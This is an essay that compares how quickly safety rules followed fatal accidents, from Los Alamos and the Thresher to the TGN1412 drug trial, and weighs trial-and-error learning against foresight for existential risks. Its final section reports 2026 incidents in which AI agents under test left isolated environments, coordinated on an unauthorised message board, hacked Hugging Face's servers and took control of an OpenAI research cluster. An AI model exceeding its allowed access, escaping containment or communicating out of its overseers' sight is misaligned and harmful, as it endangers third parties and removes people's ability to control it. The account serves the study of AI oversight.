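The agency received comments on the 2007 draft from 57 organisations and individuals, and many companies feared delay. EuropaBio, a trade association, expected parts of the guideline to delay the start of first-in-human trials. Fresenius Biotech thought that complying could take much more time and money, for data of questionable value. The UK's BioIndustry Association warned that a loose definition of "high risk" would overburden companies and harm innovation.

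These were forecasts, made before the guideline took effect by people whose companies would bear the cost. The agency met the BioIndustry Association's main objection by dropping the definition. Opposition was also far from general. In *Draft guideline on requirements for first-in-man clinical trials* (2007), the European industry federation EFPIA supported creating the guideline, drawing on comments from more than 20 companies.

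There is better evidence that MABEL doses can be too low to be useful. *First in human dose calculation of a single-chain bispecific antibody targeting glioma* describes a drug for an aggressive brain tumour, with a predicted effective dose of 0.6 mg/kg. Dividing this by a safety factor of 10 would have given a first dose of 0.06 mg/kg, but the MABEL dose was 1,040 times lower, at about 0.00006 mg/kg, and would occupy 0.17% of the target receptors. A trial that started there and doubled the dose at each step would need 13 or 14 steps to reach the predicted effective dose. Starting too low is a greater problem for patients with brain tumours than for healthy volunteers, because a patient given a dose too small to work may have no time for another treatment.

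The 2017 guideline warns that with very small doses, staff also may not know how much the patient receives, because a heavily diluted drug can stick to the walls of its container or the infusion tube.

Sims had allowed for part of this objection. She treated 10% occupancy as a starting point for drugs that switch on a receptor like CD28, and accepted higher occupancy if doctors had experience with similar drugs in humans or good reason to trust the animal data. She thought there was no simple formula for using the MABEL and that sponsors had to judge each drug separately. The developers of the brain tumour drug had a reason to keep the dose low because their antibody, like TGN1412, works by activating T cells, and they cited the London trial in explaining their choice.

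## How quickly did the rules follow, and why did the times differ?

The table compares the responses to TGN1412 with those in the three American cases. It gives the four dates for each case, with the number of days since the accident in brackets. For Los Alamos, the count starts from the second death.

| Accident | Stop order | Official finding of cause | Written rule | Rule in effect | Strength |
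|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 21 May 1946 | Date unknown | Date unknown | Date unknown | April 1947 (315–344) | Binding on the laboratory's staff |
| SL-1, 3 January 1961 | None, as the accident wrecked the reactor | 10 May 1961 (127), no definite cause | 1971 (about ten years) | 1971 (about ten years) | Binding on applicants for power plant licences |
| Apollo, 27 January 1967 | 1 February 1967 (5) | 5 April 1967 (68), source of ignition unproven | 2 April 1968 (431), for the launch-pad gas | October 1968 (about 620) | Binding within NASA's programmes |
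| TGN1412, 13 March 2006: British rule | 14 March 2006 (1) | 5 April 2006 (23), interim | By 1 May 2006 (at most 49) | 1 May 2006 (49) | Binding on trial sponsors in the UK |
| TGN1412: European guideline | As above | 7 December 2006 (269), final | March to September 2007 (374–537) | 1 September 2007 (537) | Guidance that national regulators take into account |

Every stop order with a known date came within five days of the accident. Official findings took between three weeks and nine months. The time until a rule took effect varied far more, from 49 days to ten years. Investigation accounts for little of the longest delays. The Apollo Review Board took 68 of about 620 days, and the SL-1 board took 127 days out of ten years.

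Four accidents cannot show much about why the times differ. Five explanations that can each be present or absent combine in 32 ways, and four accidents cover at most four of those combinations. People also remember these accidents because a rule followed, or seemed to follow. The SL-1 accident may only have spread an existing idea.

### Five possible explanations

An organisation that runs an activity can change it by giving an order, as Los Alamos and NASA did. The Atomic Energy Commission and the European regulators were writing rules for other organisations and invited comments first. This difference fits the timing of these four responses but not that of the British rule, which was in force within seven weeks even though the UK regulator, the MHRA, ran no trials itself.

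The table shows little sign that rules came sooner when the cause was clear. NASA never found out what started the Apollo fire. General Electric had explained the SL-1's power surge by July 1962, but the binding criteria were still about nine years away. The European guideline came three years before researchers could explain why monkeys had tolerated TGN1412. In the Apollo and TGN1412 cases, people knew early on what would have limited the harm, such as a hatch that opened outwards or a longer gap between dosing one volunteer and the next, and they could act on that without understanding everything else.

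Having a proposal ready does not explain the differences either, because all four cases had one. Los Alamos seems to have had a site in mind for a remote laboratory, and North American was already building Block II. An American textbook had discussed the spacing of first doses before the London trial. Engineers had measured the effect of a stuck rod in 1959, yet the rule after SL-1 took the longest. Ready proposals may well speed up rules in general, but showing this would require a comparison with accidents that had none.

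Pressure is harder to measure. President Kennedy's promise of a Moon landing before the end of the 1960s gave NASA a public deadline. A stop order can also create pressure if it lasts until the remedy is ready. Los Alamos could not resume critical assemblies until it had a remote laboratory, NASA could not fly a crew, and the sponsors of six British studies had suspended their work. Power companies had no such reason to hurry the Atomic Energy Commission, whose staff kept judging applications by principles the Commission had not yet published.

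The quick American rules had to bind fewer organisations than the slow one. But in this table the number of organisations can't be separated from ownership, because Los Alamos and NASA owned the activity and also had few others to persuade. The British rule again doesn't fit the pattern, because it applied to every sponsor of a certain kind of trial yet took 49 days.

### The loss of the Thresher

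A list of accidents remembered for the rules that followed them leaves out accidents that changed nothing. Three fatal tests in other fields are a fairer check, but still an imperfect one, because all three are well known and some rule followed each of them.

USS Thresher, the first of a new class of American nuclear submarines, sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy believes a pipe joint in the engine room failed, and salt water short-circuited electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. In this account, the crew tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice blocked the air pipes. According to the U.S. Navy, the court of inquiry could not establish the cause conclusively, and no further evidence has turned up.

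The Thresher's joints were a known weakness. About 3,000 of them were silver-brazed and exposed to full sea pressure. During her last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of these with ultrasound, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and found 14% substandard. If the others were no better, she sailed with some 400 substandard joints. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Declassify Thresher Data* mentions earlier joint failures on six submarines, including the Thresher. Captain Martin, who piloted the deep-diving craft that searched for the wreck, adds that Admiral Hyman Rickover, the head of the Navy's reactor programme, had insisted on welded joints in her reactor compartment, so a better method was in use elsewhere on the same submarine.

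| Date | Step | Days after the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April 1963 | The fleet commander orders a court of inquiry; the Navy restricts the depth of all submarines at about the same time | 0 |
| 5 June 1963 | The court closes | 56 |
| June 1963 | The Navy creates SUBSAFE, its submarine safety programme | Just under two months |
| 15 July 1963 | A separate board reports on the design | 96 |
| 20 December 1963 | The Navy issues the criterion for certifying submarines | 254 |

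SUBSAFE aims to keep seawater out of a submarine and to make sure that the submarine can recover if water gets in. Workers sign records of each weld, part and test, and a separate office checks them. The Navy will not certify a submarine without those records, however good the work is. The court wrote that many of the shortcomings would not have come to light if the Thresher had not been lost. This is fair for the air system, which froze within 30 seconds when the court had it tested on a sister ship, but it is too generous about the joints.

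The Thresher case supports the first explanation, since the Navy owned the submarines, and counts against the second, since nobody proved the cause. The welded joints give some support to the third. A congressional committee held hearings within three months. NavSource's *USS THRESHER LEST WE FORGET* quotes one participant who recalled "immense scrutiny and pressure" while the programme was taking shape. It also cites a newspaper estimate that builders would hold up missile submarines for five months to modify them. The Navy also restricted how deep its submarines could go, so it had its own reason to finish the work.

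This case counts most against the idea that a rule takes longer when many organisations must follow it. Martin counts eleven navy yards building and repairing submarines at the time. The Navy could bind shipyards through orders and contracts, as NASA did with North American. The number of organisations that must comply may matter less than whether one customer pays them all.

### A death in a gene therapy trial

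Jesse Gelsinger, a young man, died in September 1999 after experimental gene therapy, which introduces genetic material into a patient's cells, at the University of Pennsylvania. On 7 March 2000, the American health department announced that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would require sponsors of gene therapy trials to submit their plans for monitoring the trials (HHS, 2000). The announcement came 159 to 188 days after Gelsinger's death, depending on the day in September he died. *US tightens oversight of gene-therapy trials* (2000), a report in the Lancet, links the new measures to his death.

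Researchers already had to have monitoring plans, according to California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*, and the change only required them to send these to the FDA for review before the experiments. CancerNetwork's *FDA, NIH Increase Oversight Gene Therapy Trials* reports that several researchers had not fully complied with existing rules, so a lack of rules was not the main problem. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, already told investigators to report any serious adverse event immediately, as the trade association BIO noted when the NIH proposed revising its guidelines in December 2000.

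The FDA announced its requirement without waiting for a full review. An NIH working group on the oversight of gene therapy, which met from February to May 2000, was still at work (NIH, 2000). The MHRA likewise demanded extra expert opinion on certain trials long before the British expert group had finished.

The Gelsinger case weakens the ownership explanation, because the FDA did not run the trials and its requirement applied to many sponsors. It provides little evidence on whether a clear cause matters, because the FDA was responding to poor monitoring in several trials rather than to a medical explanation of the death. But it fits the idea that existing rules speed up new ones, since the FDA only had to add a step to a duty that sponsors already had. It also fits the idea that pressure speeds up rules. BioCentury's *Overhauling patient protections* describes public and political concern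 that reached Congress and the White House and led to the first wholesale revision of protections for research volunteers in two decades.

That wider revision was still unfinished in May 2000, when the administration announced further measures for all clinical trials. According to the White House's *New steps announced to protect participants in clinical trials* (2000), the administration proposed fines of up to $250,000 for an individual and $1 million for an institution. The fines were meant to enforce existing rules.

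### A test car in Tempe

In 2018 a car Uber was using to test automated driving struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. About three years later, in 2021, the federal road safety agency ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. The order also covered driver-assistance systems in cars customers already owned, so the death in Tempe was almost certainly not its only cause.

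This case supports ownership of the tests and the number of organisations involved as explanations for the delay, since the agency did not run the tests and its rule had to cover a whole industry. It also shows that publicity is not enough to produce a quick federal rule. Neither engineering work nor an unsolved cause explains the three years, because a reporting duty needs no new equipment and can be written without knowing what caused any particular crash.

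With these cases added, there are eight responses to seven accidents.

| Accident | What the rule required | Time until in force | Did its issuer run or pay for the activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGN1412 | An extra expert opinion before certain British trials | 49 days | No |
| Gelsinger | Monitoring plans sent to the FDA | 159–188 days, to the announcement | No |
| Thresher | Certified design, materials, building and testing | 254 days | Yes |
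| Los Alamos | Assembly by remote control | 315–344 days | Yes |
| TGN1412 | European guidance on first doses | 537 days | No |
| Apollo | A redesigned spacecraft | About 620 days | Yes |
| Uber | Crash reports | About three years | No |
| SL-1 | Design criteria for power plants | About ten years | No |

Organisations that ran or paid for the activity took between 254 and about 620 days to introduce rules, while outside regulators took between 49 days and ten years. Running or paying for the activity therefore seems to make the delay more predictable, but not necessarily shorter.

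The regulators' powers may explain some of the wide range in response times. The MHRA and the FDA decide whether a trial may start, so they could add a condition to a permission that sponsors already needed. American carmakers certify their own vehicles and need no such federal permission before selling them. The Atomic Energy Commission also issued permits, so its practice may have changed long before the formal criteria of 1971. This explanation is tentative because it comes from the same eight responses it is meant to explain.

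### Evidence from rockets and airlines

Studies with larger samples measure whether organisations fail less often after an earlier failure, rather than how quickly rules follow. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai examined orbital launches. Their sample covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Using logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with several factors, they found that organisations with earlier failures were less likely to have a later one than organisations with none.

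Madsen and Desai also estimated how fast the benefit of experience fades. After a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures and 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stayed constant, about 70% of the knowledge from a failure would remain after three years, and only 4% of the knowledge from a success. The study inferred knowledge from later launch results and did not test what engineers remembered. The comparison may also overstate how much organisations learn from failure, because an organisation that gave up after a failed launch has no later launches to count.

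The two researchers illustrate the difference with the space shuttle. A piece of insulation broke off during a flight of Atlantis in 2002 and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA investigated little. When insulation broke off Columbia on the next flight they compare, the shuttle was destroyed and its crew of seven died, and investigators recommended 29 changes. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai advises studying small failures and near misses instead of waiting for a large one, though his research suggests that organisations are bad at this.

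For airlines, what went wrong seems to matter more than how often. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied American carriers from 1983 to 1997. They started with 2,710 firm-years, each representing one airline in one year, and analysed the 1,781 in which the airline had had at least one accident or incident in the previous three years. They measured the variety of causes with the formula

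*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of causes that fall into category *i*, out of 23 categories. An airline whose four accidents all had the same cause scores 0. If the four accidents had four different causes, each *p*ᵢ is ¼ and *H* is ln 4, or about 1.39. Older events counted for less: two-thirds after two years and a third after three.

The average rate was 4.07 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. The rate was 0.88 lower (about a fifth) with a one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of causes within single events, and 1.66 lower (about two-fifths) with the same increase in variety across events. The number of earlier events had only a small effect, which was no longer statistically significant once the model included variety across events.

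Airlines with many earlier events also tended to have events with many different causes (correlation 0.82), so the two effects are hard to separate. Variety in causes helped mainly specialist airlines, which had few types of aircraft. Airlines with mixed fleets seemed to learn from other companies and from general improvements in technology.

Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that when accidents have varied causes, people have to look beyond the person at the controls. An airline executive told them about two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing, and in the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines. The airline investigated both and found that its emphasis on departing on time had encouraged the pilot and the mechanics to hurry.

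This may help explain why the historical rules were so broad. The Apollo board listed six conditions behind the fire, and the Thresher inquiry found faults in pipes, air systems and procedures. Both investigations led to changes well beyond the part that probably failed first. Los Alamos is an exception because it made its largest change after a second accident with almost the same cause as the first.

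### When a disaster changes policy

Governments respond to accidents in organisations they do not run, so they cannot rely only on their own experience. The political scientist Thomas Birkland calls sudden disasters that draw attention to a problem "focusing events". In *After Disaster* (1997), he argued that they create a chance to change policy, but that the outcome depends on whether an organised group is ready to use it. In the United States, seismologists and engineers pressed for changes to earthquake policy, while hurricane policy had no comparable professional community.

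His account better explains why proposals made before an accident matter. A proposal needs people who will argue for it when attention is high. MABEL dosing had such people in the British industry task force, but the 1959 measurement of a stuck rod is not evidence that anyone was pressing for a general rule.

### Rules that weaken and rules that grow

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by 2003. It lost only one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard. Naval Sea Systems Command, which oversees the SUBSAFE programme, points out that Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified. Other changes in submarines and training surely contributed, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

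Even so, the programme weakened after about twenty years of success. Reviews in the mid-1980s found complacency, and people had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy ordered a review in 1984 and set up an independent safety office in September 1985. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 gave the effort more urgency. The Navy also used the Chernobyl reactor accident to refocus the programme, according to a comparison of naval and spaceflight safety by NASA (2002). Staff now train every year with a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

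Safety rules are sometimes weakened deliberately. A former official in the SUBSAFE office recalled in the NavSource collection that one shipbuilder had been arranging contracts through a different naval office to avoid SUBSAFE checks. He said the Navy closed this loophole in 1996 by listing who was authorised to do such work.

NASA's comparison with the Navy came too late to help Columbia. The report, dated 20 December 2002, recommended that NASA consider the Navy's system of independent checks and make more use of past failures in training. Columbia lifted off on its last flight 27 days later.

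A rule can also become more burdensome than the danger justifies, as some drug developers feared when regulators lowered first doses. The Navy reduced this risk by limiting SUBSAFE to flooding and recovery, and leaving fire, weapons and reactors to other programmes. It changed the criterion 37 times in the first 11 years before putting the requirements into a manual in 1974. Later, when submarines had become better at recovering from flooding, it changed what SUBSAFE covers.

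## Did the learning depend on surviving a first accident?

The US Navy could keep revising SUBSAFE because it had lost one submarine and still had the rest of its fleet, its shipyards and its engineers. Whether people needed an accident to learn depends on what the accident contributed. It may have given them knowledge nobody had, or the will to act on something they already knew, or it may have merely coincided with a change already under way.

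### Knowledge, will or coincidence

At Los Alamos, the second death created the will to ban hand work. Daghlian's accident had already shown that a slipping reflector could kill in an instant, and the physicists learned little more about that danger from Slotin's. The group had kept working by hand after moving to Pajarito Canyon in April 1946, and nobody banned the practice until Slotin's accident. This makes coincidence a weaker explanation, although Paxton's wording suggests that a remote laboratory was already planned.

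The Apollo fire also mainly made NASA willing to act, though there is a stronger argument here that the accident led to new knowledge. Investigators did learn something new when they burned a full-scale mock-up. But NASA could have run that test in 1966, after Hilliard Paige's warning, and did so only after three astronauts had died.

TGN1412 is the one case better explained by a lack of knowledge than by a lack of will. Nobody knew that the antibody would set off a cytokine storm at such a low dose, and the standard tests could not have revealed it. The argument for a lack of will is that a textbook had discussed the spacing of doses and an experiment published in 2003 would have supported a much lower first dose. However, drug developers had run tens of thousands of trials without a major incident, so until the London trial they had little reason to distrust the usual method for this one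 kind of drug.

The SL-1 accident had little to do with the rule that followed it. Argonne had known since its first experiments that withdrawing the central rod alone could make the core critical, and the Atomic Energy Commission said it wrote the criteria to meet the needs of licensing. The best evidence that the accident created the will to act is the Commission's immediate survey of licensed reactors, which suggests real alarm, but the binding criteria came ten years later. If committee minutes from the early 1960s cited the accident, that would change this conclusion.

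Only one of the four accidents revealed something that people could not easily have found out beforehand. People at Los Alamos and NASA already knew enough to act but needed a push, and a push from an accident helps only if they are still able to respond afterward.

### What survived

People died or were badly hurt in all four cases, but each time a laboratory, an agency or a regulator survived, with its staff, records and authority. These institutions could learn because the harm was limited, evidence of the cause remained, people could stop the activity, and they had time to change it before the next trial.

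Slotin's accident shows that it is easier to learn from an accident when the harm is limited. If the burst had grown into an explosion and killed everyone in the room, the laboratory would have lost Schreiber, its best witness and the man who led the move to remote work.

After the London trial, researchers still had some of the antibody and could test it again. Without it, they could not have ruled out a bad batch, which would have called for stricter manufacturing rather than a lower first dose. But the evidence does not have to be complete. After the Apollo fire and the loss of the Thresher, investigators needed only enough of it to see which precautions would have limited the harm.

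Somebody must also notice the harm. In all four cases this took hours at most. Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how American regulators handle risky technologies, point out that persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took some 25 years to accumulate, while people kept spraying it.

If nobody can halt the activity, more people get hurt during the investigation. The Air Force kept testing in oxygen-filled chambers after the Apollo fire, and two airmen died. NASA and the MHRA could each order a halt within days.

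After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA had about 20 months before it put a crew into the redesigned spacecraft. If the launch planned for February 1967 had gone ahead with another Block I spacecraft, the next crew would have had the same hatch. In Rennes, only one night passed between the first volunteer's admission to hospital and the next dose for the rest of his group, and nobody stopped that dose.

These conditions make learning possible but do not guarantee it. Daghlian's accident met all four, and Los Alamos had 273 days to change its methods before Slotin's accident.

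### The case for small errors

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies become safer by taking risks and making mistakes. His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts anticipation, in which a central authority tries to predict and prevent dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with a danger after it appears and come out better prepared.

Wildavsky's argument, as *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) describes it, starts from the premise that nobody can foresee most of the effects of a new technology. He added that the same act or object usually brings both safety and harm, so banning a danger may also remove a protection. His third step, the rule of sacrifice, holds that a whole society stays stable only if its parts take risks. If firms, towns and laboratories never face small failures, society loses the ability to deal with surprises. In his view,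 people should therefore "sample the unknown in small doses". As evidence, he noted that society had become safer even though new hazards kept arriving.

Wildavsky preferred anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. In *Anticipation Versus Resilience* he set strict conditions for this, requiring people to know what will happen, when, how and how much, and then to act on it. Otherwise, he thought, prevention wastes resources that people will need when something unexpected goes wrong.

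He had sketched the argument in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to the editor written days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He wrote that "without error there is no learning", and that a demand for guarantees against error would have stopped the steam engine. But he also wanted the country to rely on several sources of energy so it could cope if one failed, and he would have limited nuclear power if it had looked likely to dominate.

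Short, a sociologist, found the conclusion too sweeping. He pointed out that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered, often because governments paid for the monitoring, so better health is partly a result of anticipation. He also thought Wildavsky gave too little weight to who gets hurt, since one person's experiment may harm another.

### Errors that end the trials

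The philosopher Nick Bostrom rejects trial and error for one class of danger. In *Existential Risks* (2002) he defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. After such an outcome there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". He adds that people's instincts and institutions grew out of disasters that humanity as a whole survived, such as epidemics and world wars, so they are a poor guide to anything worse.

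Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, takes the same position in *The Precipice* (2020), where he calls for foresight because such risks allow no second chances. In an interview for Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), he acknowledged that humanity mostly learns by trial and error.

If each trial has an independent chance *p* of killing everyone, the chance of surviving *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 100 trials with a 1% risk each, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Anyone still alive after the hundredth trial would have a perfect safety record, just as they would if *p* had been zero.

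Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice assumes that each trial endangers only a part of society, so that the rest can watch and learn, whereas Bostrom and Ord are concerned with trials that endanger the whole. Wildavsky had accepted an exception for such trials ten years before his book. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, people would need to anticipate difficulties from which they could not recover. The remaining dispute is over how often such trials occur and whether anyone can recognise them beforehand.

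Wildavsky and Bostrom disagree most about dangers that might be unrecoverable and that nobody understands well. Wildavsky saw poor understanding as a reason to rely on resilience. Bostrom argues that it doesn't justify waiting, because people have to act on their best estimate of a risk even if the danger later turns out never to have existed.

Wildavsky wrote before Bostrom, but his 1979 letter contains a reply. He argued that people can imagine endless evils, so ruling them out one by one would cost a fortune and still leave the unimagined ones. Washington Legal Foundation's *Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction* (2020) dismisses a one-in-six chance that the world will soon end, the kind of figure it finds in Ord's book, as a claim to knowledge that nobody can have. An essay published by IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, disputes that humanity could destroy itself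 and holds that people can recover from any error likely to occur in the normal advance of science.

Bostrom and Ord argue that a danger is no smaller because its probability is hard to estimate, and that a critic who calls it negligible is also making an estimate. They add that humanity's past recoveries don't prove it would recover from a worse disaster, since they all followed disasters that left most people alive.

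The accidents at Los Alamos, in Idaho, in Florida and in London fit Wildavsky's theory in one respect, because each hurt a few people and the institutions around them kept operating. They cannot settle the dispute, because a list like this could not include an accident that left nobody to investigate it.

Morone and Woodhouse combine the two approaches. They recommend that regulators first limit how much damage an error can do, then test the danger deliberately rather than wait for experience, and relax the limits if the results are reassuring. Two cases in which people acted without a death prompting them show what this can involve.

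### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released would heat the surrounding air, and the fusion might spread through the whole atmosphere. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely. J. Robert Oppenheimer still travelled to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Compton later recalled that they had agreed experiments were needed to make sure.

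Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, wrote up the calculation in 1946. At a temperature *T*, fusing nuclei produce energy at some rate *P*(*T*). The hot air also loses energy at a rate *L*(*T*), mainly as X-rays from its electrons, which escape because air is transparent to them. The three physicists defined a safety factor:

*S*(*T*) = *L*(*T*) / *P*(*T*)

The reaction can spread only if *S* falls below 1. They found that *S* stayed above 1 at every temperature, though it fell as the air grew hotter. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they estimated it from the size of the nuclei and chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints their conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions was "likely to be started". They still asked for further work because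 the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

The first bomb test, in July 1945, was a year before this report. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calls it "entirely false" that the physicists went ahead unsure whether everyone would die. It says they had already dismissed Teller's idea on the blackboard. Bethe's recollection supports this, since he said in a 1982 interview, quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". Wiescher and Langanke stress that without measurements nobody could call ignition impossible. The two accounts are compatible, because the physicists had good theoretical grounds for confidence but no data to check them against.

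In the 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure these reactions. The experimenters, who for security reasons were not told why the figures were needed, found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. The question mattered more by then, because designers were moving from the first bomb, which had the force of 20,000 tons of TNT, to weapons up to a thousand times as powerful.

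The physicists were right, and checking took only some weeks of calculation, a train journey and, later, an accelerator. They acted before anyone had died because the first accident would have killed everyone, and because known physics let them estimate the danger on paper. But their answer allowed the project to continue, so nobody had to give anything up. According to a 1959 magazine article that Nautilus cites, Compton would have gone ahead only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. No estimate was ever high enough to test whether he would have stopped.

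### Genetic engineering without an accident

The biologists who first moved genes between organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, did give something up. The technique raised the fear that a harmless laboratory bacterium might acquire dangerous genes and escape. Morone and Woodhouse trace this concern to a scientific conference in 1973. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and discussed bacteria that could resist antibiotics or infect new hosts. They also discussed "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers insert many random pieces of DNA without knowing what will result.

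In 1976 the NIH, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines that set precautions according to the hazard. The most dangerous permitted experiments required laboratories with air locks, showers and systems to decontaminate the air. Biologists also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, usually a strain called *E. coli* K-12, to limit the harm if any escaped.

The NIH banned six classes of experiment unless it granted an exception:

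- work with more than ten litres of culture;
- deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment;
- use of DNA from certain disease-causing organisms;
- use of genes for toxins that harm vertebrates;
- creation of certain plant diseases;
- transfer of drug resistance to organisms that cause disease.

Researchers then tested the dangers they feared. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion K-12 bacteria, which all died within days. Over two years, researchers found none in the stools of 64 people who worked with the strain. In a "worst-case" experiment, scientists put a virus's DNA into the bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, and it did so less often than the virus itself. Critics replied that even this one result revealed a new route of infection. Other work showed that some strains could settle in people taking antibiotics.

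Most scientists found the results reassuring, and the NIH relaxed the rules for K-12 in 1978 and exempted most of this work in 1981. By spring 1982 it banned no class of experiment. Biologists had needed special laboratories, and some of their work had been restricted for up to six years. In hindsight the rules were stricter than K-12 required, but nobody knew that in 1976. By the time Morone and Woodhouse wrote, thousands of experiments had caused no known harm to health. This record cannot show how many accidents the guidelines prevented, if any.

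These tests were the kind of trial and error Wildavsky wanted, with the protection needed under Bostrom's argument. The method works only if engineers can stage the feared event at a safe scale. Reactor engineers could not do this for the worst accidents. A 1975 government study estimated the chance of such an accident at one in a billion per reactor per year, and experts were still arguing over its conclusions ten years later.

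Biologists could act before anyone died partly because the people who raised the alarm also ran the experiments, and the agency that wrote the rules funded their work. They also had reason to fear outside control, since Senator Edward Kennedy was promoting a bill to regulate the research. But the guidelines still took about three years from the first conference, as long as the American road safety agency took to require crash reports after the death in Tempe.

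### Learning from near misses

Near misses, events that could easily have caused serious harm but did not, meet all four conditions for learning while hurting almost no one. On 9 June 1985, a main pump supplying water to the steam generators at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shut down. *Your Book Review*, a review of *Safe Enough?* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes twelve equipment malfunctions in the next 20 minutes. Several were common-mode failures, in which one cause disables more than one system, and the backup pumps also failed.

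An engineer who assumed that failures were independent would think such a night almost impossible. If twelve devices each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of all twelve failing together would be 0.01¹², or one in a trillion trillion. The near miss showed, without any deaths, that the plant's defences were not independent. Two years later, Wildavsky and Nichols warned in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that safety systems may interfere with one another, so adding more does not necessarily make a plant safer.

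There is some measured evidence that organisations learn from events of this kind. Haunschild and Sullivan's airline study counted both incidents and accidents, but it combined them in its figures, so it does not show how much airlines learned from incidents alone.

Near misses often don't motivate people to act. Operators at the SL-1 reactor had logged dozens of cases of control rods sticking or moving badly, but their supervisors kept it running.

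## Which rules followed the AI test accidents of 2026?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had warnings of this kind in late May 2026, when one of its teams noticed an AI agent using an unauthorised message board and saw that agents had reached the internet from environments meant to be cut off from it. On 5 July, other staff opened a security incident after agents overloaded an internal service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the incident did not know about the message board. Staff repaired the service, and the company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. By 11 July, agents in those evaluations had broken into another company's systems.

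### The attack on Hugging Face

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. OpenAI was testing how well several of its own models could hack. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent had to exploit a software weakness and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it puts on its public models because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI (2026) reported in its first disclosure of the accident that the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and had searched for them there.

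OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI concluded that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and that some took greater risks the longer they worked on a task.

Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. The attack ended on 13 July. Some of the agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and had gained full control of a research cluster by 19 July. The day counts below start from 13 July.

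### Who noticed, and how late did the public hear?

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and admitted its part on 21 July, eight days after the attack.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November, says that by OpenAI's own account it learned of this from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its security team discovered the activity internally. The programmer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), based on an OpenAI conference talk, makes the two versions easier to reconcile. It reports that OpenAI had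 already investigated when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, and only then discovered that its agents were behind the attack. By this account, OpenAI had noticed trouble in its own systems but needed Hugging Face's help to learn how far it had spread.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In early August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). Meta blamed a mistake by an outside testing company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to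 misconfigurations by a single testing firm, so a rule that binds only a developer's own staff may not address the whole problem.

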